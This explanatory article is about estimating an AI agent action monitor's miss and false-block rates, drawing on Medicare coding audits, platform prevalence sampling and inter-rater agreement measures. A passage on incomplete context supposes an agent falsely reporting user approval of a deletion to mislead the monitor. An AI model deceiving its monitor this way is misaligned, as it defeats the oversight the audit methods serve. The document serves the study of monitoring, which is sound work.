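| Maryland | 886 | 12.0% | 1.8% to 22.3% |
| Wyoming | 76 | 18.5% | −7.0% to 44.1% |

Maryland's interval is more than seven times as wide as Massachusetts's, although the samples are similar in size, probably because a few claims are heavily weighted. In the national estimate, for example, 44 claims for one type of urinary catheter contained $54,634 of overpayments, which became $851 million after weighting. An operator that breaks down a monitor's miss rate by team or type of command will also get imprecise estimates, and after fewer splits, because it will have far fewer errors to start with.

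### When a missing record counts as an error

Most of the 6.55% has little to do with choosing the wrong code. The examples in this table come from CMS's own guide to the programme:

| Category | Example | Improper payments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient documentation | A laboratory sends blood test results but no order for the test | $15.3 billion | 53.0% |
| Medical necessity | A fully independent patient stays in an intensive rehabilitation hospital | $4.4 billion | 15.3% |
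| No documentation | A supplier of diabetic test kits sends no records | $3.5 billion | 12.0% |
| Incorrect coding | The notes support a cheaper office visit than the one billed | $3.2 billion | 11.1% |
| Other | An arm brace turns out to be exercise equipment, which Medicare doesn't cover | $2.5 billion | 8.5% |

The two documentation categories make up 65% of the total. CMS (2026) stresses that the rate doesn't measure fraud and that it includes payments for which reviewers had too little information to decide. If every payment in those two categories had been proper, the rate would be about 2.3%. The range from 2.3% to 6.55% runs from the best case to the worst, and an operator can calculate the same kind of range for unreadable verdicts.

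Counting missing records as errors makes sense for Medicare, because the provider is responsible for keeping them and loses money if it doesn't. An action monitor isn't responsible for keeping records, so if an operator failed to store the conversation behind a deletion, counting the approval as a miss would treat a logging failure as a monitor error. The operator should categorize these cases separately and report the miss rate with and without them.

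Changes in how strictly reviewers apply documentation rules can also dominate a trend. Medicare's improper payment rate rose from 3.6% in 2008 to 12.4% in 2009, after CMS started to apply its review rules more strictly. Incorrect coding rose only from 1.3% to 1.5% of payments, while payments with insufficient documentation rose from 0.6% to 4.3% and payments for care judged medically unnecessary rose from 1.4% to 6.3%. Someone who saw only the total would have thought that billing had become much less accurate in a year.

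### Overpayments, underpayments and upcoding

Until 2003, Medicare subtracted underpayments from overpayments and published the net rate. Since 2004 it has added them, which gives a gross rate. Bills for a fairly simple visit by a new patient show why this matters. From 73 reviewed bills, CMS projects that Medicare overpaid about $19.3 million for these visits and underpaid about $23.0 million. The gross error rate is 6.3%, but the net rate is about −0.5%, which looks like nearly perfect coding. (The sample is small, and the interval around the gross rate runs from 2.2% to 10.4%.)

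Subtracting underpayments from overpayments makes less difference across the whole programme. Overpayments came to $27.9 billion and underpayments to $1.0 billion, so the net rate would be about 6.1%. Much of this 28 to 1 ratio comes from the rule on documents, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that providers lean heavily towards charging too much. A bill with no supporting records normally counts as an overpayment, whatever the provider did for the patient.

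Coding errors are a fairer test of whether providers err in their own favour. Upcoding means billing for a higher level of service, or a better-paid one, than the record supports. CMS's figures by claim type add up to $2.3 billion of upcoding, compared with $1.0 billion of underpayments from all causes. Coding errors therefore favour the provider by at least 2 to 1, a clear imbalance but far smaller than 28 to 1. The same distortion could arise in an audit of a monitor. If relabellers call an action dangerous whenever they lack context, approvals will look worse, blocks will look better, and an unbiased monitor will seem biased toward approval.

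The choice of records also affects the direction of the errors an audit finds. For follow-up hospital visits billed at the highest level, CMS projects $490.5 million of overpayments and $11.9 million of underpayments. This imbalance is expected, because a coder who wrongly picks the highest level can only have gone too high. Likewise, an auditor who relabels only a monitor's approvals will find errors in one direction, however the monitor behaves.

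False blocks raise a monitor's block rate and misses lower it, so the two kinds of error can cancel out. Adding the errors together avoids this but doesn't show whether the monitor is making more misses or more false blocks. At launch, the monitor in the earlier examples made 34 misses and 399 false blocks in 100,000 reviewed actions, a total of 433 errors. A monitor with 134 misses and 299 false blocks would have the same total but let through about four times as many dangerous actions. An operator therefore has to report the miss rate and false-block rate separately and compare each with its launch value. A higher miss rate with a lower false-block rate would suggest that the monitor has shifted toward approving actions. If both rates rise, the monitor has become worse at telling dangerous actions from safe ones.

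### What happens to coding when money depends on it

Financial incentives can make codes more accurate. *Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy* (Burns et al., 2012) combined 32 British studies that had checked hospitals' codes. The median accuracy was 83%. For primary diagnoses, the main reason for a hospital stay, it rose from 73.8% to 96.0% after England introduced Payment by Results, which tied hospitals' income to their codes.

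The review can't establish that the payment system caused the whole improvement, because the earlier and later studies covered different hospitals and used different methods. An accuracy figure also doesn't show the direction of the errors. At 96% accuracy, the remaining errors could be random, or they could all make patients seem sicker than they were.

In *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004), Silverman and Skinner tracked the share of US patients with pneumonia or another respiratory infection whom hospitals put in the highest-paying category. Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points in non-profit hospitals, 23 points in for-profit ones and 37 points in hospitals that had recently become for-profit. Nobody recoded the records, so the study is closer to a comparison of monitors' approval rates than to an audit. Sicker patients could explain a general rise,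 but they are a less convincing explanation for the much larger rise in hospitals whose owners stood to profit.

Under Medicare Advantage, Medicare also pays private insurers to cover people, and pays more for sicker members. The program's improper payment rate was 6.09%, or $23.67 billion, according to Fierce Healthcare. That is slightly below the rate for bills that Medicare pays directly, but incentives can still affect coding in private plans. Geruso and Layton estimated in *Upcoding* (2020) that people in these plans get risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would if Medicare paid their bills directly. Some of the extra diagnoses behind those scores will be real ones that a doctor with no incentive to record them would have left out. An audit that checks only whether the record supports each code will pass these diagnoses.

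Developers who tune a monitor are also under pressure to make it approve more, though not because anyone pays for each approval. Users complain to them about false blocks, while most misses go unnoticed. A vague policy could hide the resulting bias. If the rules allow either verdict on a doubtful force-push, a monitor could approve every such push without the auditor recording a single error. To find this bias, the auditor would have to mark doubtful cases as a separate group and compare how often the monitor approves them over time.

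### Discovery samples and what they can prove

The Office of Inspector General (OIG), the watchdog for the US Department of Health and Human Services, uses samples of claims to decide whether providers owe Medicare money. Its free statistics program, RAT-STATS, calculates sample sizes, generates the random numbers for choosing claims and projects the results to all the claims under review. The program also reports the seed, the starting number for the random draw, so a provider that disputes the audit can reproduce the sample and check that nobody swapped in worse claims. Audits of an AI monitor's log could easily report the seed too, so that others can check that nobody replaced the sampled decisions with ones that make the monitor look better.

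Providers that settle fraud cases often sign a corporate integrity agreement, which commits them to regular outside reviews. For years, many of these agreements required the reviewer to start with a discovery sample of 50 paid claims. If the net overpayment was 5% or more of the total paid for those claims, the reviewer had to draw a full sample, large enough to estimate the overpayment to within 25% at 90% confidence.

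A discovery sample is a cheap way to find serious problems, but it gives very limited reassurance. If all 50 records are correct, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

The provider could be getting one record in 17 wrong. If the reviewer finds one error in the 50 records, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 9%.

The 5% trigger is similarly rough. Suppose all claims are worth the same and each is either correct or completely unpayable. A provider that gets 8% of its claims wrong would avoid the full sample about 23% of the time, which is how often a sample of 50 would contain two errors or fewer. A provider that gets only 3% wrong would have to do the full sample about 19% of the time. Providers can also pass because the trigger uses a net figure, which lets underpayments offset overpayments. If 50 claims of $100 contain $300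 of overpayments and $200 of underpayments, the gross error is 10% but the net error is 2%.

A random sample of 50 records is almost useless for checking an action monitor if dangerous approvals are rare. If one approval in 500 is dangerous, a sample of 50 approvals will contain no dangerous ones about 90% of the time. If that rate triples, the sample will still contain none about 74% of the time.

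### Which end of the interval to use

When OIG asks for money back, it usually projects the overpayment from the sample and claims the lower limit of a 90% confidence interval. Suppose it samples 100 of a provider's 10,000 claims and finds an average overpayment of $60 per claim, with a standard deviation of $200. The interval for the total is

10,000 × (60 ± 1.66 × 200 / √100),

or about $268,000 to $932,000. The best estimate is $600,000, but OIG would ask for $268,000. If the method works as intended, the true total will be lower than the amount claimed only about 5% of the time. The provider gets the benefit of the doubt, and the government accepts that it will usually recover too little.

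An auditor certifying that a system is safe should use the upper limit, because the auditor has to give the benefit of the doubt to the people an error would hurt. In the earlier relabelling example, the interval for the whole log ran from 41 to 578 dangerous approvals. An operator deciding whether the monitor may keep its access to a production database should plan for 578, while a customer demanding a refund from the monitor's vendor could safely claim 41.

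The two limits can also be too far apart to settle whether a monitor meets its standard. That sample only narrowed the miss rate to between 17% and 74%, so it could prove neither that a monitor accepted at 20% had become worse nor that it still met the standard. An operator that keeps a monitor running until someone proves a fault is applying the recovery auditor's rule to a safety decision, and the less the operator samples, the longer the monitor will stay in use.

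The upper limit from OIG's formula is also less reliable than the lower limit. Overpayments are usually zero for most claims and large for a few, so a sample that misses the large ones will underestimate both the average and the spread, making the upper limit too low. A sample with no overpayments gives an interval from $0 to $0. That interval does no harm when used to set a repayment, but it would be absurd to treat it as proof of safety. For rare errors, an exact limit like the one used for the 50 clean records is much safer.

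In coding audits in England's NHS, auditors recode a sample of hospital episodes, typically 200 at an acute hospital trust, and compare the percentage of correct codes with fixed thresholds. They have not used either limit of a confidence interval. The long-standing pass marks are 90% for primary diagnoses and main procedures and 80% for secondary diagnoses and procedures, with a higher tier at 95% and 90% respectively. A trust that gets exactly 180 of 200 primary diagnoses right passes, though the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 85% to 93%. A trust whose true accuracy is 87% would pass about one time in eight. That may be tolerable for hospital statistics, especially with repeated audits.

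An accuracy threshold would be a poor way to judge a monitor. If 0.2% of actions are dangerous, software that approves everything is right 99.8% of the time, which is more often than the launch monitor, at 99.6%.

### Rare errors and incomplete context

Random sampling, published exclusions and separate reporting of the two kinds of error all transfer easily to action monitors, but audits of monitors need much larger samples when the errors are rare. CERT's reviewers found errors in 36% of the inpatient claims they checked from skilled nursing facilities, so even a modest sample gave them hundreds of errors to study. To estimate a 10% error rate to within a fifth of its value, an auditor needs about 860 randomly chosen records. Estimating a 0.2% rate of dangerous approvals with the same precision takes about 48,000.

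Coding auditors also have a clearer question to answer, which is whether the code follows from the patient's notes. If the doctor wrote down the wrong illness and the coder coded it faithfully, the coder was right. An auditor checking a monitor should record both whether the verdict was reasonable given the input and whether the action was dangerous. These answers can differ, as when the monitor lost the user's "don't push" message and approved the push. Its verdict was reasonable given the input, but the action was dangerous.

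Even a complete record can mislead the auditor. CMS warns that the payments it counts as correct may include fraud that reviewers didn't detect. Providers write the records that CERT checks, so a bill for a visit that never happened can pass if the provider also invents the notes. Part of a monitor's log likewise comes from the agent under review. If the agent falsely reports that the user approved a deletion, that report could mislead both the monitor and the person who later relabels the decision. For high-risk actions, the auditor should check such statements against the user's own messages and the state of the affected system.

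## How content moderation audits find what was wrongly left up

Medical coding errors are common enough that a modest sample contains many of them. Social media companies have a problem closer to an action monitor's, because they remove a tiny share of posts and have to look for missed violations among the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram carried hundreds of billions of pieces of content in one quarter and that the company removed less than 1% of it.

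A platform can report excellent removal figures while missing most violations. Facebook (now Meta) publishes a "proactive rate", the share of removed content that it found before any user reported it. For hate speech, the rate had passed 97% by October 2021. But a company would also have a 97% rate if it removed 100 hateful posts, 97 of which it had found itself, and left 900 up. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the proactive rate doesn't show what the company is missing, and called a different measure, prevalence, its most important metric.

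### Sampling views instead of posts

Prevalence is the share of content views that showed something against the rules. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) describes how the company estimates it:

1. Meta draws a sample of views, either at random or from strata. A post seen a million times is a million times as likely to be in the sample as a post seen once.
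2. Human reviewers compare each sampled post with the rules. At least two people label it, and a third breaks any tie.
3. Meta uses the labels to estimate the rate for all views. If it sampled some strata more heavily than others, it has to weight them to undo this.
4. It publishes a range, or only an upper limit for very rare violations. The figure for terrorist propaganda on Facebook in late 2021 was "at most 0.05%". A simple random sample would need about 6,000 views, none of them violating, to support that limit.

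Facebook (2019) compares measuring prevalence to measuring air pollution, where regulators care about the concentration people breathe. A vile post adds nothing to prevalence if nobody opens it, but can add a lot if it goes viral. Views before Facebook takes a post down also count, so prevalence combines slow removals with posts the company never detected or wrongly cleared. An action monitor has no equivalent of a slow removal, because the action doesn't run until the monitor has evaluated it.

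The sample covered the parts of Facebook and Instagram that supply more than 90% of views, but violations could be concentrated in the rest. If 0.1% of the covered views and 1% of the remaining 10% were of violating content, the true rate would be 0.19%, almost twice the published one. Actions that fixed rules allow without review could distort a monitor's figures in the same way.

A tiny percentage can also represent a very large number of cases. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) gave the company's first prevalence figure for hate speech, 0.10% to 0.11%. According to Fortune (2020), the Anti-Defamation League, a US civil rights group, replied that this could mean 10 billion views a week. Both descriptions are fair, so an operator should publish both the rate of dangerous approvals and their estimated number.

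Prevalence shows how much harm is getting through, but it isn't a miss rate. Like the elusion rate, it can be tiny while a monitor misses half of all dangerous actions, and it falls if agents propose fewer of them. Checking a monitor against its accepted miss rate requires labels on blocked actions as well as allowed ones.

### What the published rates show

YouTube's version of prevalence is the violative view rate, the share of video views that break any of its rules, excluding spam. Meta publishes a separate rate for each kind of violation, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable. These come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and Google's *Transparency Report*:

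| Platform and violation | Earlier range | Later range |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, nudity and sexual activity | 0.10% to 0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07% to 0.08% (Q2 2026) |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.15% to 0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20% to 0.21% (Q2 2026) |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | 0.09% to 0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14% to 0.15% (Q2 2026) |
| YouTube, all rules except spam | 0.63% to 0.72% (Q4 2017) | 0.08% to 0.09% (Q4 2024) |

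The ranges in each pair don't overlap, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the changes. But we can't tell from the ranges whether the content or the measurement changed.

Meta has changed how it measures prevalence at least once. Instagram's rate for nudity rose from between 0.06% and 0.07% to between 0.09% and 0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the rate only "appeared to increase", because new training and workflows had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. The same announcement, from March 2026, said that Meta had begun to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Meta attributes the later fall in nudity on Facebook to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but the switch to AI measurement could account for some of the fall. To find out, Meta would have to label the same set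 of views using both methods.

YouTube's rate halved in one quarter of 2021, from about 0.20% to 0.10%. Google says each figure reflects the method used in that period, so this drop too could be partly a change in measurement. Rule changes also affect the rate. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised it in early 2025, which could happen without any change in the videos themselves.

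### What outside reviewers checked

Outside experts reviewed these methods in 2019, 2021 and 2022 and broadly approved of them each time, but none of the reviews checked whether the labels were right.

Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group, seven academics from fields such as criminology, law and political science, to assess its metrics. Facebook paid them, but Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019) says the fee was fixed and paid in full before they wrote anything. *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019), Facebook's summary of the findings, says the group considered prevalence a reasonable measure and the company's audit of its reviewers well designed "if executed as described". The group couldn't check whether the audit was carried out that way, because it had no user data and didn't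 audit the data behind the metrics.

The group also made 15 recommendations, and Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) answers each one. The group asked Facebook to publish accuracy rates, and Facebook replied that accuracy is hard to define because reasonable people disagree about ambiguous posts. The group also asked it to report the share of posts that break the rules, as well as the share of views that go to such posts. Facebook said this would need a separate labelling effort. A sample of views contains very little information about posts that hardly anyone sees, and none about posts that Facebook removes before anyone sees them. Facebook was also wary of weighting violations by seriousness, because it would need a scale that worked across types of violation and countries.

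Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to review YouTube's method. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, called it "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", but he had no access to the underlying data and didn't evaluate the quality of the human ratings. His conclusion also gives the violative view rate as about 0.01%, which is the margin of error; his table puts the rate at 0.18%. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young examined Meta's controls and calculations for the last quarter of 2021. It found the results fairly stated, but expressly gave no opinion on how Meta identified or labelled violations.

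These reviews are good evidence that the companies' sampling and arithmetic were sound. But Instagram's nudity rate moved in 2025 because of changes in labeling, and an auditor who never relabels a sample can't detect that kind of change. An operator that hires an outside auditor for a monitor should give the auditor some of the sampled actions to relabel without seeing the original labels.

### Letting a classifier choose what to review

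A random sample of views contains very few violations, so YouTube sorts videos by a classifier's risk score and samples the risky groups more heavily. Barnett illustrates the method with an invented day on which YouTube samples 4,000 views. The last column multiplies his sample sizes by his violation rates:

| Group | Share of all views | Violating | Views sampled | Violations expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
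| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score yet | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |

The sample would contain about 24 violations, compared with 8 in a random sample of the same size. After weighting, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 6,900 random views. But the lowest-risk group contains a fifth of all violating views, and the sample would include about one of them, so a single day's figure is rough (0.2%, give or take 0.1 percentage points). Averaging a quarter's daily samples narrows the margin to about 0.01 points, the same margin YouTube published.

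YouTube adjusts the sample sizes every day according to the violation rates it found over the previous 90 days. Barnett suggests also calculating averages over shorter periods, since a 90-day average may respond too slowly when rates are changing quickly. YouTube puts very new videos in the group with no score instead of putting them in the lowest-risk group by default. A monitor's operator could usefully do the same with actions that its scoring model couldn't read.

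Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, gives every item its own chance of selection instead of sorting items into groups. Dobi and colleagues calculate an item's sampling weight as

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε),

where ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and ε is the small constant that keeps low-scoring items in play. Suppose ν and γ are both 1, ε is negligible, and two images have 10,000 views each. If one scores 0.02 and the other 0.60, the riskier image is 30 times as likely to enter the sample, but counts for one-thirtieth as much if it does. At Pinterest, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy, compared with sampling by views alone.

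The system can draw such a sample in one pass through the day's log. For each item, it picks a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(*U*) / weight, then keeps the items with the smallest results. An operator could sample a monitor's log the same way, using predicted harm in place of views.

A language model then labels the sampled items. It takes each item's image and text along with the written policy, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Before Pinterest launches a metric, the model has to pass a test on items that policy experts have labelled. In internal tests, its accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', in relative terms. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) with recall, was within about 0.5% of theirs.

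F1 is the more useful comparison when violations are rare, but it depends on precision, which varies with how common violations are in the test set and may be much lower on ordinary traffic. The claim "as good as our reviewers" also leaves open how good the reviewers are.

Pinterest prefers not to correct its main figure for the model's errors and tracks them separately, so its intervals cover sampling error but not labelling error. Dobi and colleagues write that daily swings in many policy areas come more from how reviewers or models interpret the policy, and from changes in what people post, than from sampling. They add that more labels alone won't help when interpretation is the problem. This limit matters for Pinterest because its system can already label more than a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review.

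When Pinterest updates the scoring model, it calculates prevalence with both the old and new scores and checks that the estimates agree within the margin of error, as they should if only the selection of items has changed.

### Why appeals are a biased sample

Appeals give a platform a steady supply of cases to review again, but users choose which cases those are. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If users appeal 40% of the wrongful removals and only 5% of the correct ones, the platform will receive 40 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. It will reverse 47% of the decisions it reviews, although only 10% of its removals were wrong. If users have given up on appeals, the reversal rate could instead understate the share of removals that were wrong.

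Counts of restored posts can mislead too. Dividing them by the number of appeals does not give a reversal rate, because Facebook also restores posts when it discovers a mistake itself, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook users appealed 769,800 removals for hate speech, and Facebook restored 293,000 posts, or 38% of the number of appeals. For spam, users appealed only 21,600 removals, but Facebook restored 54.1 million posts.

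Appeals provide even less information about what a platform wrongly left up. Someone whose post is removed knows about the removal and has a reason to object. Before anyone appeals a decision to leave a post up, someone has to see the post, report it, learn that the platform took no action, and care enough to appeal. In the first half of 2025, Tumblr's owner decided 6,215 appeals from EU users about their own content or accounts, and users won 52% of them, according to Automattic's *Report Appeals*. For the second half of the year, Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists nine valid appeals from people who had reported someone else's content, one of which succeeded.

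More people contest decisions to leave content up when they have somewhere to appeal them. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes at an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions for EU users. Of about 12,400 eligible disputes, 39% concerned content that a platform had left up and 16% concerned users' own removed content. Where the centre reviewed the content, it disagreed with the platform in 63% of the cases about posts left up and 52% of those about removals. Platforms therefore leave up many posts that break their own rules, but the 63% rate can't be applied to all reported posts, because people choose to dispute the decisions they find most objectionable.

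The centre also rules for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the content. This happened in 72% of its decisions, mostly in cases about suspended accounts. Counting these defaults would raise the share of overturned decisions from 59% to 88%, even though they don't show whether the platforms were right.

User overrides of a monitor's blocks have the same bias, so an operator shouldn't add them to the random sample it uses to estimate error rates.

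### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that use automated moderation to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their systems. In 2024, the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* added standard reporting templates, which include a section on automated moderation and its accuracy. Very large platforms report every six months, within two months of the end of each period. The first period under the templates ran from July to December 2025.

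The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that it also doesn't specify which posts a platform should test or whose labels count as correct, so each company could choose the figure that makes it look best. For example, a platform might have a million posts, 1,000 of which break the rules. If its software removes 100 of those and nothing else, it is 99.91% accurate and every removal is correct, but it has missed 90% of the violations.

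Wei and colleagues argue that the law should be read as requiring both precision and recall. Recall is 1 minus the miss rate, and estimating it requires finding violations among posts that stayed up. They recommend sampling by classifier score to keep labelling affordable. Standard templates make reports easier to compare, but two platforms' error rates are comparable only if both used similar samples and standards.

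Meta began publishing precision worldwide in its voluntary reports in December 2025, more than six years after the advisory group asked for accuracy rates. In the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta described its errors as less than 0.1% of all content produced. That figure looks far better because the denominator includes all the content Meta did not remove.

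Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers estimate precision from samples of content that Meta acted on. Precision therefore measures wrongful removals and can't show which violating content was left up. A platform could raise its precision by removing only the most blatant violations, so a precision figure needs to be read with a prevalence figure.

An operator shouldn't use Meta's 91% as a target for a monitor. Most of the launch monitor's blocks were false, which may be worthwhile if a false block makes an agent retry once and a missed action destroys a database.

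### Weighting a monitor's misses by harm

Platforms weight violations by views because a post does more harm when more people see it. A command usually runs once, so an operator would have to weight it by the damage it could do. Suppose agents propose 200 dangerous actions, of which 190 would each take an hour to repair and 10 would each take 100 hours, for a total of 1,190 hours. A monitor that misses 30 of the 200 has a miss rate of 15%, but it lets through 2.5% of the potential damage if all 30 are minor and 86% if they include the 10 serious ones.

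Platforms can count views, but harm scores are partly guesswork, and any mistake in them carries over into the weighted figure. An operator could start with facts the log can record, such as the number of files a command would delete, whether a backup exists, and whether data would leave the company.

### Harmful commands that nobody notices

The public helps platforms find some of the harmful posts they missed, because a post stays visible until someone removes it and the people who see it can report it. If a platform won't supply a post it left up, Appeals Centre Europe can still judge it by following the user's link. By contrast, an AI agent's harmful command may run in a second on a private machine. If it copies a password to another server, the user may see only that the task finished.

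People don't report dangerous commands they didn't notice, so an absence of complaints is very weak evidence that a monitor catches most dangerous actions. User reports are a poor guide even at Pinterest, where Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports. Sampling approved actions may be the only way to find the dangerous ones a monitor missed, and the command text won't always be enough to recognise them. The operator should also store what each high-risk command did, including which files it changed and where it sent data, because that record may be all that is left to examine when someone relabels the action.

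## Whether the people and models who relabel can be trusted

A good record of what a command did is useful only if the person or model relabelling the command can recognise danger. Users' approvals are a poor substitute for expert labels because users approve dangerous commands too. Without known correct labels, the usual check is to have two relabellers judge the same actions separately and compare their labels.

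Agreement between relabellers is only weak evidence that their labels are correct. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes between stability (one person gives the same labels again later), replicability (different people, working independently from the same written instructions, give the same labels) and accuracy (the labels match a trusted standard). Comparing two relabellers tests replicability but not accuracy. If both wrongly believe that force-pushes are harmless, they'll give them the same wrong label.

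### Five measures of agreement

Suppose two people relabel the same 1,000 actions. They agree that 5 are dangerous and 985 are safe, but disagree on the other 10. Each person calls 5 of those 10 dangerous, so each calls 10 actions dangerous in total.

Let *N* be the number of actions, *a* the number both people call dangerous, and *s* the number they disagree on. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of actions that the first and second person call dangerous, and *p* the average of the two shares.

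- **Raw agreement** is the share of actions with matching labels, *A* = (*N* − *s*) / *N*. It is easy to explain and works well when both labels are common.
- **Cohen's kappa** is (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*), where *E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) is the agreement expected if both people handed out their labels at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and is the usual choice for two relabellers.
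- **Gwet's AC1** has the same form with a different baseline, (*A* − *G*) / (1 − *G*), where *G* = 2*p*(1 − *p*). Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, designed it to stay stable when one label is rare.
- **Krippendorff's alpha** for two people and two labels is 1 − (2*N* − 1) × *s* / (*n*₁*n*₀), where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the total numbers of "dangerous" and "safe" labels they gave. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, explains, the general version allows any number of people and missing labels, so it suits a team in which each person sees only part of the sample.
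- **Agreement on dangerous cases**, or positive agreement, is 2*a* / (2*a* + *s*). It estimates how often one person calls an action dangerous when the other does.

The first column of results is for the example. The other columns show the results if the two people never agree that an action is dangerous, or if dangerous actions are common.

| Measure | 5 both dangerous, 985 both safe, 10 split | 0 both dangerous, 980 both safe, 20 split | 495 both dangerous, 495 both safe, 10 split |
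|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| Agreement on dangerous cases | 50% | 0% | 99% |

If two people each flagged 10 of the 1,000 actions at random, they would agree on about 98% of the actions, because both would label nearly all of them "safe". The 99% agreement in the example is about halfway between that 98% and perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.49. AC1 uses a baseline of 2% instead of 98%, so it stays close to the raw agreement rate. AC1 would be 0.98 even if the two people each flagged 10 actions and had none in common.

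*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) shows that raw agreement is a weighted average of agreement on each label. Here, agreement on dangerous cases gets 1% of the weight, so a team could raise its raw agreement by including more easy actions. If it added another 9,000 file searches that both people call safe, raw agreement would be 99.9% and AC1 0.999, but agreement on dangerous cases would still be 50%.

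For a monitor, the team should first report agreement on dangerous cases, along with the counts behind it. The counts matter because 50% is a rough estimate here, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 74%. The team should also report how many actions each person called dangerous. If the same person had flagged all 10 actions the two disagreed on, agreement on dangerous cases would still be 50% and kappa 0.50, but that person would have found 15 dangerous actions and the other 5. Kappa or alpha is worth adding for comparison with other studies.

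### One checklist, three rates

Three specialists in a Turkish emergency department used the same checklist to judge whether the same 117 patients had needed their urinary catheters. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (Çetin and Danış, 2026) reports that one specialist would have called 0.9% of the catheters inappropriate, the most senior one 8.5%, and the third 25.6%.

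The first specialist and the senior one agreed on 92.3% of patients, with an AC1 of 0.92. But their kappa was 0.17 and their agreement on inappropriate cases was 18%, because the first specialist flagged only one of the ten cases the senior one flagged. A reader who saw only the AC1 would not know that their rates of inappropriate cases differed tenfold.

Much of the disagreement came from one line of the checklist, which listed bladder problems caused by nerve damage as a valid reason for a catheter. One specialist ticked it for 44 patients, another for 6 and the third for none. The form gave stroke as an example cause, and Çetin and Danış think the first specialist probably took a stroke diagnosis as sufficient, while the others also looked for a documented bladder problem. When Çetin and Danış replaced the first specialist's answers on this line with the senior specialist's, the gap between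 the highest and lowest rates shrank from 30-fold to 6-fold.

The specialists had no practice round. A team relabelling agent actions could easily have the same trouble with a rule against "destructive commands on shared systems" if one person applies it to any shared server and another only to production databases. The team should try the rules on a pilot batch, discuss the disagreements and add its conclusions to the written instructions. It should then measure agreement on new actions that each person labels alone. Krippendorff warns that settling doubts by consensus during labelling produces deceptively high agreement.

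### The dispute over kappa

Kappa's critics think it exaggerates how much agreement is due to chance. Gwet argues that people guess only when they are unsure, so most of their agreement on easy cases is real. In his example, two raters sort 125 people into plus and minus. They agree on 118 pluses, disagree on 7 people and never agree on a minus. Raw agreement is 94%, yet a close relative of kappa is slightly negative, which Gwet considers a paradox. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* similarly objects that kappa gives experts no credit for correctly recognising that most cases belong to the common class.

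The critics also have experimental evidence. For *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (2022), Zhao, Feng and colleagues had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen, then arranged their answers into 384 sessions of 100 paired judgements. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could estimate how much of the agreement was luck. Raw agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability, AC1 72%, and kappa and alpha only 31%. In the sessions with a 99-to-1 split, kappa averaged 0.04 when true reliability was 0.56.

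Vach and Gerke (2023), however, point out in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa* that AC1's baseline is the *disagreement* expected between two independent raters. For a fixed level of raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one label gets rarer, even though agreement by chance becomes more likely. If two raters each call 90% of cases positive and agree as little as is mathematically possible, AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. They also reject Gwet's proof that AC1 is less biased, because the proof measures bias against a "true" value taken from his own model of guessing. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than kappa, but the two estimate different things, so lower variability doesn't make AC1 a better version of kappa.

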